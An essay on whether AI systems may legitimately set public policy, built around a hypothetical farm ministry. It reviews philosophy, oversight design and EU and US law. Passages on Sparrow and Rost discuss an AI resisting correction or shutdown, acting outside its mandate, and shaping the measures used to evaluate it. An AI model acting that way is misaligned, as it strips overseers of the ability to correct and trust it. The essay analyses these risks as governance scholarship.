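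Ministries could also give people only the cases where their judgment improves the result. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people and an AI rated the accuracy of AI-written answers, and the AI's confidence determined which rating was used. This reached 90.3% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for individual raters without help. Part of the gain came from taking a majority vote among the raters. Showing raters evidence without the AI's verdict had been the most useful kind of assistance in an earlier round, but it made no significant difference once the raters had become more accurate.

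If officials reviewed only the AI's low-confidence directives, they would never see a plan that the AI was confidently wrong about. The ministry could also send them a random sample of the high-confidence directives.

A ministry could also measure how much its officials defer to the AI. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, randomized which households' risk scores social workers would see. The ministry could do the same with small subsidy decisions, comparing the choices of officials who saw the AI's recommendation with the choices of those who did not. It could also plant errors to test whether officials catch them, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If officials caught 18 of 20 planted errors in district quotas but only 3 of 20 in forecasts of grain prices, the ministry would know that their approval is a much better check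 on quotas than on forecasts. Planting errors would also make errors more common, which might keep reviewers alert. But the ministry can only plant errors that somebody there knows how to make.

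## Would such rule be legitimate if its results were good?

Suppose the AI system has set farm policy for twenty years, nobody has gone hungry, and careful trials show that its directives are the reason. Each spring a northern grower still gets a letter with the amount of sorghum she must plant, and an inspector fines her if she plants wheat instead. She may accept that the letter is correct and still ask what gives the state the right to enforce it.

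Philosophers call power legitimate when whoever holds it has a right to use it. Some judge a government only by its results, and others only by how it makes decisions, such as whether the people affected had a say. Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that both matter. Judging only by results would allow a court to treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. Nobody who judged only by procedure could object to a court that treated everyone with respect but usually convicted the wrong person.

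### The case for obeying

Bad policy kills people. Suppose 10,000 people would starve over twenty years under an elected cabinet's farm policy, and 500 under the AI's. Both governments fine growers who disobey, so growers are no freer under the cabinet. Anyone who prefers the cabinet therefore has to explain why giving voters a say in farm policy justifies 9,500 more deaths.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* makes a similar argument about traffic. Police can enforce the rules of the road, but an AI could coordinate every vehicle, and a government would find it hard to justify giving up such benefits. The argument holds only if everyone affected has good reason to accept what the AI decides.

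In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. The grower already has reasons to protect her soil, earn a living and help feed her neighbours. Suppose that out of 100 fields, the system picks the right crop for 80, she would pick the right crop for 60, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree about 44 fields, and the system is right about 32 of them. If she overrules it every time they disagree, she gets 60 fields right instead of the 80 she would get right by following it.

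Raz concluded that a directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, instead of becoming one more reason to weigh. The person may still refuse to follow a directive that is obviously mistaken. Raz gave the example of a long sum in which exactly one of the numbers has a fraction. Anyone can see, without adding the numbers up, that a whole-number total is wrong. An order to sow sorghum in a lake would be an obvious mistake in the same way.

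Raz's test gives the state less authority than it would probably want. It applies person by person and subject by subject, so a grower who knows her fields better than the system has no duty to follow its directives, though the inspector will still fine her if she doesn't. Raz later added an exception for matters that are more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. The test also depends on which reasons the grower already has. If planting sorghum lowers her income but protects city families from famine, obeying helps her act on those reasons only if she already had a duty to share that risk. People disagree about whether she did, and they can't settle it by pointing to twenty good harvests.

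Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, defends something close to the whole arrangement. He imagines that a society finds a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it clearly beats human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. His argument for using an AI like the box has three premises:

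1. A society should judge policies by its own fundamental values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics.
2. It should carry out the policies that serve those values best.
3. In some fields, AI is better than people at finding and enacting those policies.

Sætra calls the defence shallow partly because he assumes the third premise and leaves out bias, surveillance and liberty. He also requires that people keep democratic control over society's fundamental goals, that a human council supervise the system, and that there be a backup in case it fails. He thinks such a society could be more democratic than existing ones, because more people could take part in a debate about values than in one about tax tables.

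The weak point is that values and policies are hard to separate. Citizens might vote for "secure food and fair treatment of every region", but that vote wouldn't settle whether northern growers should carry the risk of a bad sorghum harvest. If the system decides, it is making a value choice, but if citizens decide, they have to study farm policy again, which the system was supposed to spare them. Sætra accepts that technical questions are political too. According to the University of Oslo, he has also argued that people who value human involvement in politics may need new and stronger defences of it.

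### Being right and being in charge

The view that good results justify an AI ruler resembles an old argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. Danaher sets it out in steps, following the philosopher David Estlund:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure leads to them, and the legitimacy of a procedure depends on them.
2. In any society, some people know better than the rest which outcomes these are.
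3. Procedures are therefore more likely to be legitimate if those people have most or all of the power to decide.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund argues that being right doesn't give an expert authority over anyone, and he calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. A heart surgeon may know what a patient should eat, but she has no right to fine him for eating butter. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that anyone with a reasonable point of view could accept. People can reasonably refuse to be ruled by university graduates, for instance, because graduates as a group may have biases that nobody has identified.

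An AI has no social class, so it may escape that suspicion. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues more generally that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by AI. But people can also be suspicious of whoever built the system. Sætra concedes that putting AI in power partly means putting the companies that make it in power, and that most of them want to maximise profit. He sees no reason for any group to object to the magical box, which, unlike the farm ministry's system, has no makers.

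The expert/boss fallacy shows that knowledge isn't enough for authority, but knowledge and results can still matter. Estlund points out that a coin toss would be a fair way to choose between two policies, yet hardly anyone wants to govern that way. He also describes a plane crash after which a flight attendant orders an uninjured passenger to help the wounded. The passenger never agreed to obey her, but Estlund argues that he has a duty to, because it would be wrong to refuse.

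An AI that could direct food to starving districts might have authority of this kind during a famine. But the attendant's authority ends with the emergency, while the farm system issues a directive every spring. After twenty years without hunger, it is hard to argue that the grower would be wrong to refuse an order that would produce 3% more food.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* would keep some decisions with people (*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, 2026) however capable the system is. 

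*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* lists decisions that affect fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or call for moral judgement in context. An enforced planting order is coercive, and nobody can reverse it after planting. The list may be too broad, since a speeding fine is coercive too. But the paper also points out that a thousand minor subsidy changes could ruin a region even if none of them needed a minister's attention, so some institution must be able to see the overall pattern and correct it.

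### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Algocracy in Danaher's sense doesn't require computers to seize power, and officials can remain in their posts. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

His illustration is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so a novel might sit next to a kettle. Workers know this saves space, but they can't find anything unless the software gives them a route. Growers could end up in the same position after twenty years of directives. They would know the system is meant to produce good harvests, but they could no longer plan a season without it.

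Danaher argues that growers need to know more than the system's general purpose, because treating people as moral equals means letting them examine the factors behind the decisions that bind them. They don't need to know every detail. Sætra replies that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and that better decisions require accepting this. He is right to compare AI with real governments instead of ideal ones. But United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* points out that a person can question a flawed human judgement, appeal it and sometimes overturn it, which is much harder when a system makes millions of decisions a day.

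One response to the threat is to resist it by blocking or dismantling the systems. Danaher doubts that this would work, because the technology is everywhere. He also doubts that it would be right, since an algorithm that finds tax evaders brings in money for schools and hospitals. Such an algorithm could also be fairer than human inspectors, if its designers can keep human prejudice out of it.

The other response is accommodation, which means keeping the systems and finding ways for people to stay involved. Danaher considers four:

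- People could review what the algorithms decide. But some systems are too complex to review, and ordinary citizens would depend on experts to explain the rest, which leads back to epistocracy. *Beyond transparency* similarly argues that common ways of explaining algorithms leave the public dependent on others.
- Drugs or implants could improve people's thinking. Modest improvements might reduce the gap between citizens and experts, but not the much larger gap between people and the algorithms.
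- Citizens could watch the authorities with their own cameras and sensors. This would give them more data, but they would still have to make sense of it.
- Each person could have an AI assistant to interpret the other systems. But the person might simply defer to the assistant.

Much of the world now has such assistants. The grower can ask a chatbot what the 4,000 pages mean for her farm, and it may find a mistake that she can take to the ministry. That makes it easier for her to contest the directive, but if she can't follow the chatbot's objection either, she has only gained another adviser she can't check. Danaher used the example of chess, which people working with a computer were then said to play best, and noted that strong human players could hurt their team by second-guessing the machine. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner usually adds nothing.

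Danaher thinks it might work to combine laws that allow only reviewable systems with technology that helps everyone review them, but he is pessimistic about getting both in time. He weighs the loss of participation against better results and fairer treatment, so his argument doesn't show that every algocratic government is illegitimate. His approach might support rule by AI if the alternative were famine.

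### Reasons the public can reach

Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari make a more specific argument about government agencies, which get their authority from laws that elected representatives pass:

1. An agency's decision is democratically legitimate only if it serves the lawmakers' ends and rests on reasons that fit those ends and that the public can access.
2. Machine learning reaches decisions through statistical operations that don't give the public such reasons.
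3. A decision that machine learning determines therefore lacks democratic legitimacy, even if it is accurate.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) describes the test as whether the authority can connect a decision to the relevant facts and rules in a way the people affected can access. Beckman and colleagues, who don't reject every use of machine learning, also consider how far it replaces decisions that people used to make for accessible reasons, and whether the institutions around it still provide reasons.

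The planting plan in the sorghum directive could be legitimate if the ministry adopted it because of the rainfall records and published them, even if nobody knew how the system found the plan. The 95-day reserve would not be legitimate if nobody could follow the only argument for it. Abiri suggests substitutes for when an agency can't explain each decision, such as published principles for the whole system, short letters that give reasons, and a second review for anyone who objects. But a letter that says only "the system found this best" would give people little reason for the decision.

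*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* argues that parliament can't meet the requirement just by debating and approving the system's goals once. Lawmakers can't foresee everything a changing system will do, and requiring officials to account for a particular system makes them spell out its goals. A parliament that approved "more food per hectare" might learn only from such an account that the system was leaving poorer land fallow.

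Perhaps legitimacy doesn't depend on what ordinary people can find out. Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, describes Anthony, a conscript in a just war whose justification only a few top politicians know. Forcing him to fight seems wrong, which suggests that people should be able to tell whether power over them is legitimate. Brinkmann nevertheless argues that they can't always tell, because injustice can make an exercise of power illegitimate and can be hidden.

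Public reasons could never guarantee that citizens would recognise legitimate rule, which weakens one motive for demanding them, but this doesn't show that a government may leave them out. A planting order might be unjust in a way nobody can detect, but publishing the reasons for it would still let growers find the injustices that people can detect.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes rule illegitimate only when it leads to a breach of duties to the public or of the public's rights. A minister owes the grower an explanation, so she wrongs the grower by hiding her reasons. But an algorithm doesn't seem to have duties in the same sense, any more than a hailstorm that destroys the wheat does, so its opacity may not wrong anyone.

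Unlike a hailstorm, the directive depends on people to carry it out. Parliament gives it legal force, the ministry posts the letter, and a court enforces the fine. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats the people who use algorithms in government as agents who exercise authority on the public's behalf. On that view, officials still have a duty to give reasons when they pass the decision to a system that has no such duty.

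Volkov's point would be stronger if no official had any part in the directives, though the people who set up the arrangement would still have owed the public reasons for doing so. Because standards made for human rulers don't apply to algorithms with quite the same force, he concludes that critics of algocracy need new arguments, not that algocracy is legitimate.

### What a people achieves for itself

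Donahue offers one such argument, which would still apply if the AI always made the right decision:

1. A people, and not only the individuals in it, should have adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement.
2. Rule by whoever is most likely to be right, whether human or machine, doesn't provide that opportunity.
3. Such rule is therefore fundamentally flawed, however good its decisions are.

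Suppose a country argues for three years about hunger in a poorer neighbouring state, then votes to tax itself and send grain. If an AI had ordered the same tax, the neighbours would have been fed just as well, and sooner. But the country's citizens could not say that they had faced the question together and done the right thing. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* similarly argues that even if a system correctly predicts what citizens would decide, democracy also requires them to make the decision together and be accountable for it.

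This objection explains what a people could lose under a perfect ruler, but not how much the loss matters. If three years of debate meant that thousands starved, few people would think the achievement worth it. The objection is also weaker against Sætra's proposal, because a people that chose its own goals could take moral credit for them even if an AI calculated its fertiliser subsidies. The objection seems strongest for decisions such as war, punishment and aid, where the choice itself expresses what a people stands for.

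### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. A slave whose master is kind and lets him do as he likes is still a slave, because the master could change his mind tomorrow. Pettit calls this domination. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the idea to a superintelligent AI that cares about human welfare:

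1. One party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it does so.
2. Interference is arbitrary unless something forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them.
3. People could not force a superintelligent AI to do this, because it could defeat their attempts to limit its power.
4. Such an AI would therefore dominate them, however kind it was.

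Sparrow argues that an AI government would not be legitimate even if it consulted people and carried out only what they wanted, because citizens must also be able to stop a government whose reasons don't convince them. He doubts that anyone could build an AI that could never want to harm people, and warns that such an AI would be unable to change the view of human interests it started with.

Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. A grower who depended on the system's goodwill might praise its plans in public and keep her doubts to herself. She would be behaving like a subject even if the system had never punished anyone for complaining.

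This argument is more convincing against a superintelligence than against the farm system. If parliament can switch the system off and still has a workable planting plan of its own, people can force the system to respect their interests. Parliament or the minister might dominate the growers, but that problem is familiar and has known remedies. If nobody dares to switch the system off, the argument applies to it too, even if it is far from superintelligent.

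Critics also think Pettit asks for too much. Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that enough of a person's fellow citizens could always overpower her by acting together, so if the mere capacity to interfere makes someone unfree, nobody can ever be free. A defender of AI rule could say that a reliably kind machine is no worse than reliably decent neighbours. One difference is that neighbours would have to organise, and some would probably refuse, while a single system would not need anyone's agreement.

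### Rost's six tests

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of good government assume, without saying so, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. When they do, citizens can follow their rulers' reasons, judge their record and notice when they abuse their power. To find out what happens without this assumption, he develops six tests and applies them first to existing institutions and then to a superintelligent system.

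He gives the system a modest role. It has a defined task, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty, and lower levels of government keep all other powers. People can suspend, replace or dissolve it, and must renew its mandate at regular intervals. He also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. The system still fails four tests, regardless of how it is built.

| Test | Existing institution | Problem with a superintelligent system | What might repair it |
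|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Citizens can't assess its reasons | New theory |
| Non-domination | European Commission | Citizens can't effectively contest what it does | New theory |
| Subsidiarity (keeping power at the lowest level that can use it well) | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Its powers keep growing | Better design |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Better design |
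| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers can't judge its explanations or its performance | Mostly technical progress |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | Roman dictators | It may be able to resist | Technical progress, though this is disputed |

The Roman dictator shows what corrigibility has depended on in the past. In 458 BC, according to the traditional account, Cincinnatus took full power to deal with a military crisis, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost argues that such dictators gave up power because they were only somewhat more capable than those around them, lived among people who expected them to resign, and would have suffered if they hadn't. A superintelligent system might lack all of these restraints, though Rost leaves open the possibility that it would decide for itself that accepting correction is wise.

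The system's powers could grow even if it never sought more. Legislatures might vote to give it more jobs because it did the first one well. In a crisis, it might act outside its mandate, and people might approve afterwards because the action worked. Many problems also have no clear boundaries, so a system in charge of fertiliser could have good reasons to ask for control of rivers. Rost thinks rigid constitutional limits, crisis rules agreed in advance and independent rulings on disputed boundaries might help. These are hard to design, but governments already know how to think about such problems.

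Rost doesn't think better design can solve the problems with legitimacy and non-domination. Hiring more auditors won't give citizens reasons they can assess if no human could follow the reasoning. Pettit's usual remedy for domination is to reform the institution, but here the domination comes from the capability gap. Philosophers would have to work out what justification and control could mean for people who can't understand their ruler. Rost limits this argument to reasoning no human could follow. If the reasoning is only opaque, better tools might make it readable, and the problem with legitimacy would become technical.

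### Why checks might fail together

In existing institutions, one check can make up for a weakness in another. A central bank may explain its decisions badly but still answer to parliament. Institutions can also share a weakness, however, as rival AI reviewers do when they were trained on the same data. If a court, a parliamentary committee and an audit office all rely on the same ministry experts to tell them what a directive does, and those experts can no longer follow it, all three checks could fail at once, even though each institution kept its legal powers.

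Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together because all three depend on citizens being able to evaluate the system independently. He treats understanding the system's reasons, judging its performance and contesting its decisions as forms of this ability.

The abilities to understand, judge and contest a directive are less closely tied than Rost suggests. A ministry can test a planting plan in a field trial without understanding it, and a grower can contest a directive by proving that her field floods. Rost replies that a far more capable system could anticipate and shape the measures that people use to judge it. That danger is serious where results are slow or hard to measure, but much smaller where officials can count sacks of grain and keep the trial districts secret. Rost himself suggests limiting such a system to policy areas where people can assess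 the results.

Rost's conclusion about legitimacy may also be partly built into his definitions. Public reason requires that citizens be able to assess a ruler's reasons, and he expects a superintelligent ruler to have reasons that nobody can follow, so it is unsurprising that such a ruler fails. He answers that his tests give varied results for human institutions. This shows that the tests aren't biased against every institution, but it doesn't show that a superintelligent system could ever have passed them.

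Rost also infers too quickly that a highly capable AI's reasons would be incomprehensible, because a plan that no person could have found may still have a two-page justification. It is unclear how many important policies have such short justifications, and his conclusion depends heavily on the answer.

### More than one machine

Rost considers only a single ruling system, and accepts that several systems with different objectives might change his results, particularly for resilience and non-domination. *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree and contest each other's decisions. Several AIs could preserve some of that disagreement.

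Suppose a country has three AI systems, which aim to protect its food supply, farmers' incomes and groundwater respectively. The country is more resilient because if one system breaks down, the others can carry on, provided they don't share the same faults. If one tries to take more power, the others might block it. Growers are also less dependent on any one system, but those who need the groundwater system to protect them from the food system still rely on a machine to act in their interest. They don't control the outcome until people can decide which system prevails.

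Legitimacy would improve less, because if nobody can follow one system's reasons, an argument between three systems could be just as hard to follow. It would help if the disagreement came down to a question people could check, such as how fast the water table is falling.

Somebody also has to settle the disagreements, and a majority vote among the systems may not do it. Suppose they must choose between moving 12%, 4% or none of the wheat land to sorghum:

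- The food system prefers 12%, then 4%, then none.
- The income system prefers 4%, then none, then 12%.
- The groundwater system prefers none, then 12%, then 4%.

A majority of the systems prefers 12% to 4%, a majority prefers 4% to none, and a majority prefers none to 12%. If the systems vote on two options at a time and drop the loser, the result depends on the order. Starting with 12% against 4% leads to none, while starting with 4% against none leads to 12%, so whoever sets the order can choose the policy. If an elected minister sets it, people keep some real power, and the minister doesn't need to understand how any of the systems reached its ranking. If another AI sets it, the country is close to having a single ruler again.

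### Would people accept it?

Many people say they would give AI political power. In early 2021, IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an AI that had access to their data. Support was 75% in China, 66% in Spain and 51% among Europeans overall, but 69% of people in Britain and 60% in the United States were against it.

That survey predates today's chatbots, so opinions may have changed. Its question was also hypothetical, and a yes might express anger at politicians more than trust in machines. More recent data could help separate these motives. *Supporting the technocracy of artificial intelligence* describes a representative survey in Spain that measured support for a government led by AI, political ideology, and people's fears of losing money or status. If support were concentrated among people who fear losing status, it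 would be weaker evidence that they had considered AI rule and judged it right.

Whether such support makes AI rule legitimate depends partly on what "legitimate" means. Abiri uses the word as sociologists often do, to mean that the people subject to a power widely believe it is rightful. Measuring legitimacy in this sense mostly means measuring public opinion. The belief also matters in practice, because people who think a government is rightful are more likely to obey it when no one is checking. Good results don't guarantee this belief. Abiri points to social media platforms, which let far more people publish but faced a public backlash over their power to decide what people could see.

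People can believe that a government is legitimate, in the philosophers' sense of having a right to rule, and be wrong. They may have heard only good news about it, or be unable to imagine an alternative. If 51% of voters want an AI to direct farming, the other 49% have not agreed to it, and they may include all the northern growers who bear the risk. Governments can also mistake trust for participation. *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?* criticises an approach in which experts treat the public's demand for a say as a sign that they have not explained their policies well enough.

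Acceptance is better evidence of legitimacy if people know what they are accepting and can withdraw their support. If a country voted every five years on whether to keep the farm system, and had a workable alternative ready, the result would be better evidence than any survey. But a vote to keep the system would still not explain to the grower why she, rather than someone else, should bear the risk of growing sorghum.

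## Who answers for a harmful directive, and what would keep the decision with people?

Suppose northern growers plant the sorghum and the spring is wet. Mould gets into the crop, and the country harvests 15% less grain than usual. Traders have little to sell because they had cut their stocks when the state was storing more. By winter, bread costs 40% more and several hundred growers have gone bankrupt. People want somebody to explain what happened, and many want compensation or a resignation.

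The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between someone who acts and a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The forum must be able to find out what the actor did (information), make the actor justify it (debate), and impose consequences if the justification is poor (judgment). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses these three conditions to assess how governments oversee AI.

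### Explaining, paying and resigning

The minister is the easiest person to hold to account, because parliament can summon her and dismiss her. But if a member asks why she moved 12% of the land and not 4%, she may only be able to answer that the system recommended 12% and the panel approved it. Parliament could then dismiss her without learning why the system recommended 12%, and the same system would write next spring's directive for her successor. Parliament would do better to ask about the checks she ordered. She can explain why she didn't wait for a trial that included a wet spring, even if she doesn't understand the sorghum estimate.

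The ministry has the records and the money, but courts seldom make governments pay for bad policy. In 1947 a ship loaded with ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded at Texas City, and nearly 600 people died. The US government had arranged production of the fertiliser for countries short of food after the war. In 1953 the Supreme Court ruled that the victims couldn't sue, because federal law shields the government from claims over officials' discretionary decisions. Congress voted to compensate them two years later. A decision to replant a tenth of the north looks at least as discretionary, so American growers in this position would probably also need Congress to vote for compensation.

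The vendor's contract limits what the ministry can recover from it. If the ministry paid 20 million coins for the system and the contract caps the vendor's liability at that sum, the vendor would pay at most 4% of the cost of a 500 million coin shortage. It might pay nothing if it could show that the ministry chose the score. The developer that trained the underlying model may have no contract with the ministry. A new EU directive on product liability, which countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets injured people claim without proving negligence. But it doesn't cover damage to property used only for work, so it wouldn't help a grower who lost a field.

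Each of these parties could truthfully say that the harm also required someone else's mistake. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, argues that agencies should answer for both their own and their vendors' use of AI. Growers would then know whom to sue or petition. But taxpayers would fund the compensation, so the rule would be better at helping victims than at making officials careful.

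Rost's cases suggest that accountability depends heavily on how a government sets up its oversight. When the secret risk scores that American courts use in sentencing are wrong, neither the company nor the state has to justify the errors in any regular forum. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence before a company can sell an AI medical device, publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of reported harms, and can order recalls. Rost rates accountability as strong for medical devices and strained in sentencing, although many of the medical systems are more complex. But the FDA judges other people's products. A farm ministry that judges the safety of a system it uses has a reason to be lenient, so the power to halt a directive should belong to another body.

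### The comparison with central banks

Central banks already make policy with models that most citizens and members of parliament can't follow. In Britain, the government gives the Bank of England an inflation target of 2%, and a committee of nine sets the interest rate. The committee publishes its minutes and each member's vote, and its members answer questions at public hearings. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. The government can replace members when their fixed terms end.

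Parliament can hold the Bank to account without understanding its models, because a separate statistics office calculates inflation and anyone can compare it with the 2% target. Outside economists also have their own models. After the Bank's forecasts went badly wrong in 2021 and 2022, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, to review them. He reported in 2024 that some of the key software was out of date, among other problems.

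Missing the inflation target has weaker consequences than the hearings and letters suggest. British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, and the governor of the Bank of England wrote his letters and kept his job. Keeping him may have been fair, since energy prices caused much of the rise after Russia invaded Ukraine. Comparing inflation with the 2% target doesn't show how much of the gap better decisions would have prevented.

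A parliament could also give the farm system a public target, such as keeping bread prices within 5% of last year's and never letting the reserve fall below 60 days. A target for bread prices would leave out groundwater and growers' incomes, though. Of the three parts of the sorghum directive, the reserve is most like an interest rate, because it is a single number that the ministry can revise within months. The planting plan is much less like one, because a grower has to wait a year to reverse a bad decision, while the Bank can do so at its next meeting.

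Central bankers also face rivals who can argue with them on equal terms. If an AI system were far more capable than people at farm policy, there might be nobody at the annual hearings able to challenge its account of a bad harvest. A legislature that wanted something like a central bank for grain would therefore have to pay for outside modellers as well as hold hearings.

### What the law requires in December 2026

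American administrative law goes further than most in making officials justify general policy. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires an agency that wants to issue a rule to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer the significant ones. A court can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious". Under a doctrine named after the *Chenery* cases of the 1940s, the court considers only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so government lawyers can't offer better ones later. The court also asks, in what is called "hard look" review, whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice. If an American agency's only justification for the sorghum directive were that the system had recommended it, the agency would probably lose in court.

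An agency might win in court with a 4,000-page record, whether or not its directive was good. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that courts came to review procedure because judges couldn't assess the science. Judges can confirm that an agency compiled the evidence and answered objections, but not that its main finding is right. While the Supreme Court was considering a technical air pollution case in the 1980s, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies about what the law means, but this doesn't help a judge assess a forecast of how grain traders will behave.

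The 1946 act's rules on public comment exempt grants and benefits, which could include a fertiliser subsidy. The act also doesn't bind the president or Congress, so Congress could write the 12% into a statute without giving reasons. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court strengthened the president's control over agencies by overruling a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal. Caputo notes that this makes it simpler for the public to see who is responsible. It also makes it easier for a president who likes an AI's directive to dismiss an agency head who refuses to issue it.

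The best-known European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The article has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that include safeguards. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes the article as a general ban and criticises a European Commission plan to loosen it.

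That plan had not become law by December 2026, so the existing Article 22 still applied. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise text among the member states dropped the change. The member states announced their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that talks with the European Parliament were still to come.

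Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. The ruling makes it harder for a ministry to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign everything, and a signature might not protect a ministry that nearly always follows its AI. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered real authority rather than just formal authority.

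But Article 22 covers decisions about particular people. If the system uses data about a grower's farm to order her to plant 14 hectares of sorghum, she might have a case. The national figure of 12% isn't about anyone in particular, so she could challenge her share of the policy but not the policy itself. If a company owns the farm, she might not be able to challenge even her share, because the GDPR protects only people's data.

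The EU's AI Act contains two more provisions that sound relevant. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 86 gives people harmed by certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

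Article 14 doesn't yet apply to public bodies' systems of this kind. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, explains that lawmakers postponed the rules for the high-risk uses in the act's Annex III until 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same list of uses, so probably no one could rely on it before then.

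Neither article is likely to cover the sorghum directive, even in 2028. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, policing, border control and deciding who qualifies for public benefits, but not setting national economic policy. An AI that decided which families received food aid would therefore face stricter rules than one that decided how much food the country grew. The EU's founding treaties require reasons for general measures, but only for the EU's own legal acts. Even then, judges accept a short account of the situation and the aims, so one sentence about drier springs and another about a secure food supply could be enough.

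### The scrutable state

Caputo proposes changing administrative law so that AI makes government easier to inspect. He calls a government "scrutable" if the people who oversee it can understand why it made a decision and see who was responsible. He argues that governments have long had to choose between handling complex problems well and being simple enough to oversee. The US Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in its limits on fine particles in the air, and in the process received 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation.

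AI could make such a record much easier to understand. A parliamentary researcher could ask which assumptions the 12% depends on, and how that figure would change if traders cut their stocks by 30 days' worth instead of 20. The answers would link to the underlying data. Caputo also proposes that agencies publish a dossier on each system they use, with its purpose, test results and version history. Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its AI properly, rather than because of its expertise.

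He would also require a new round of public process whenever a model update effectively changes the rule. If the vendor updated the farm system in March and the same data then led it to recommend 17% sorghum, growers would face a different order even though no official had changed the policy. In a related arrangement, American medical regulators already let companies get advance approval for specified changes to an AI device.

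Caputo doesn't want AI to settle conflicts of value. He warns against "values laundering", in which a political choice passes for a neutral calculation. Under his scheme, the farm system could estimate harvests and show who would gain and who would lose, but elected politicians would decide whether northern growers should bear the risk.

Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, objects that the reasoning an agency displays may not be the reasoning it used. Suppose that during her election campaign the minister promised fertiliser companies' rivals that she would cut the subsidy by 8%, then asked the AI for a record that supports 8%. The dossier could be accurate and the chatbot could answer every question correctly from the record, but neither would mention the promise. Caputo himself, in a note introducing Broughel's essay, calls this danger "scrutability theater", in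 which an agency adopts the new tools and goes on much as before.

AI may also make it harder for agencies to learn from the public. Broughel cites a US Government Accountability Office survey in which nearly all of 52 rule-writing offices said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. A detailed comment used to take effort, which suggested that its author knew something or had something at stake. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 comments, 100 of them from growers who know their fields. An official who reads 500 at random will see about 50 from the growers. If AI raises the total to 100,000, she will probably see one or none. Even before chatbots made fake comments easy to write, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 American internet rule were fake, according to New York's attorney general.

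Caputo replies that courts, legislators and the public could use AI to examine agencies directly. That would help them find weak arguments, since an opposition party could rerun the ministry's figures with different assumptions. It wouldn't reveal an unwritten campaign promise, but the promise matters less if the case for the 8% cut holds up, just as it matters less that the agronomist's uncle sells seed if the agronomist's argument holds up. Broughel would rather make agencies accountable for outcomes. That works for a backlog of licence applications but is harder for a planting plan, because its results arrive once a year and depend on the weather.

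### Who has to do the reasoning?

Cofone argues that courts and agencies must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, although AI can make this harder. On a strict reading, a ministry could not adopt a directive if nobody there could follow the argument for it, even if the directive would prevent a famine.

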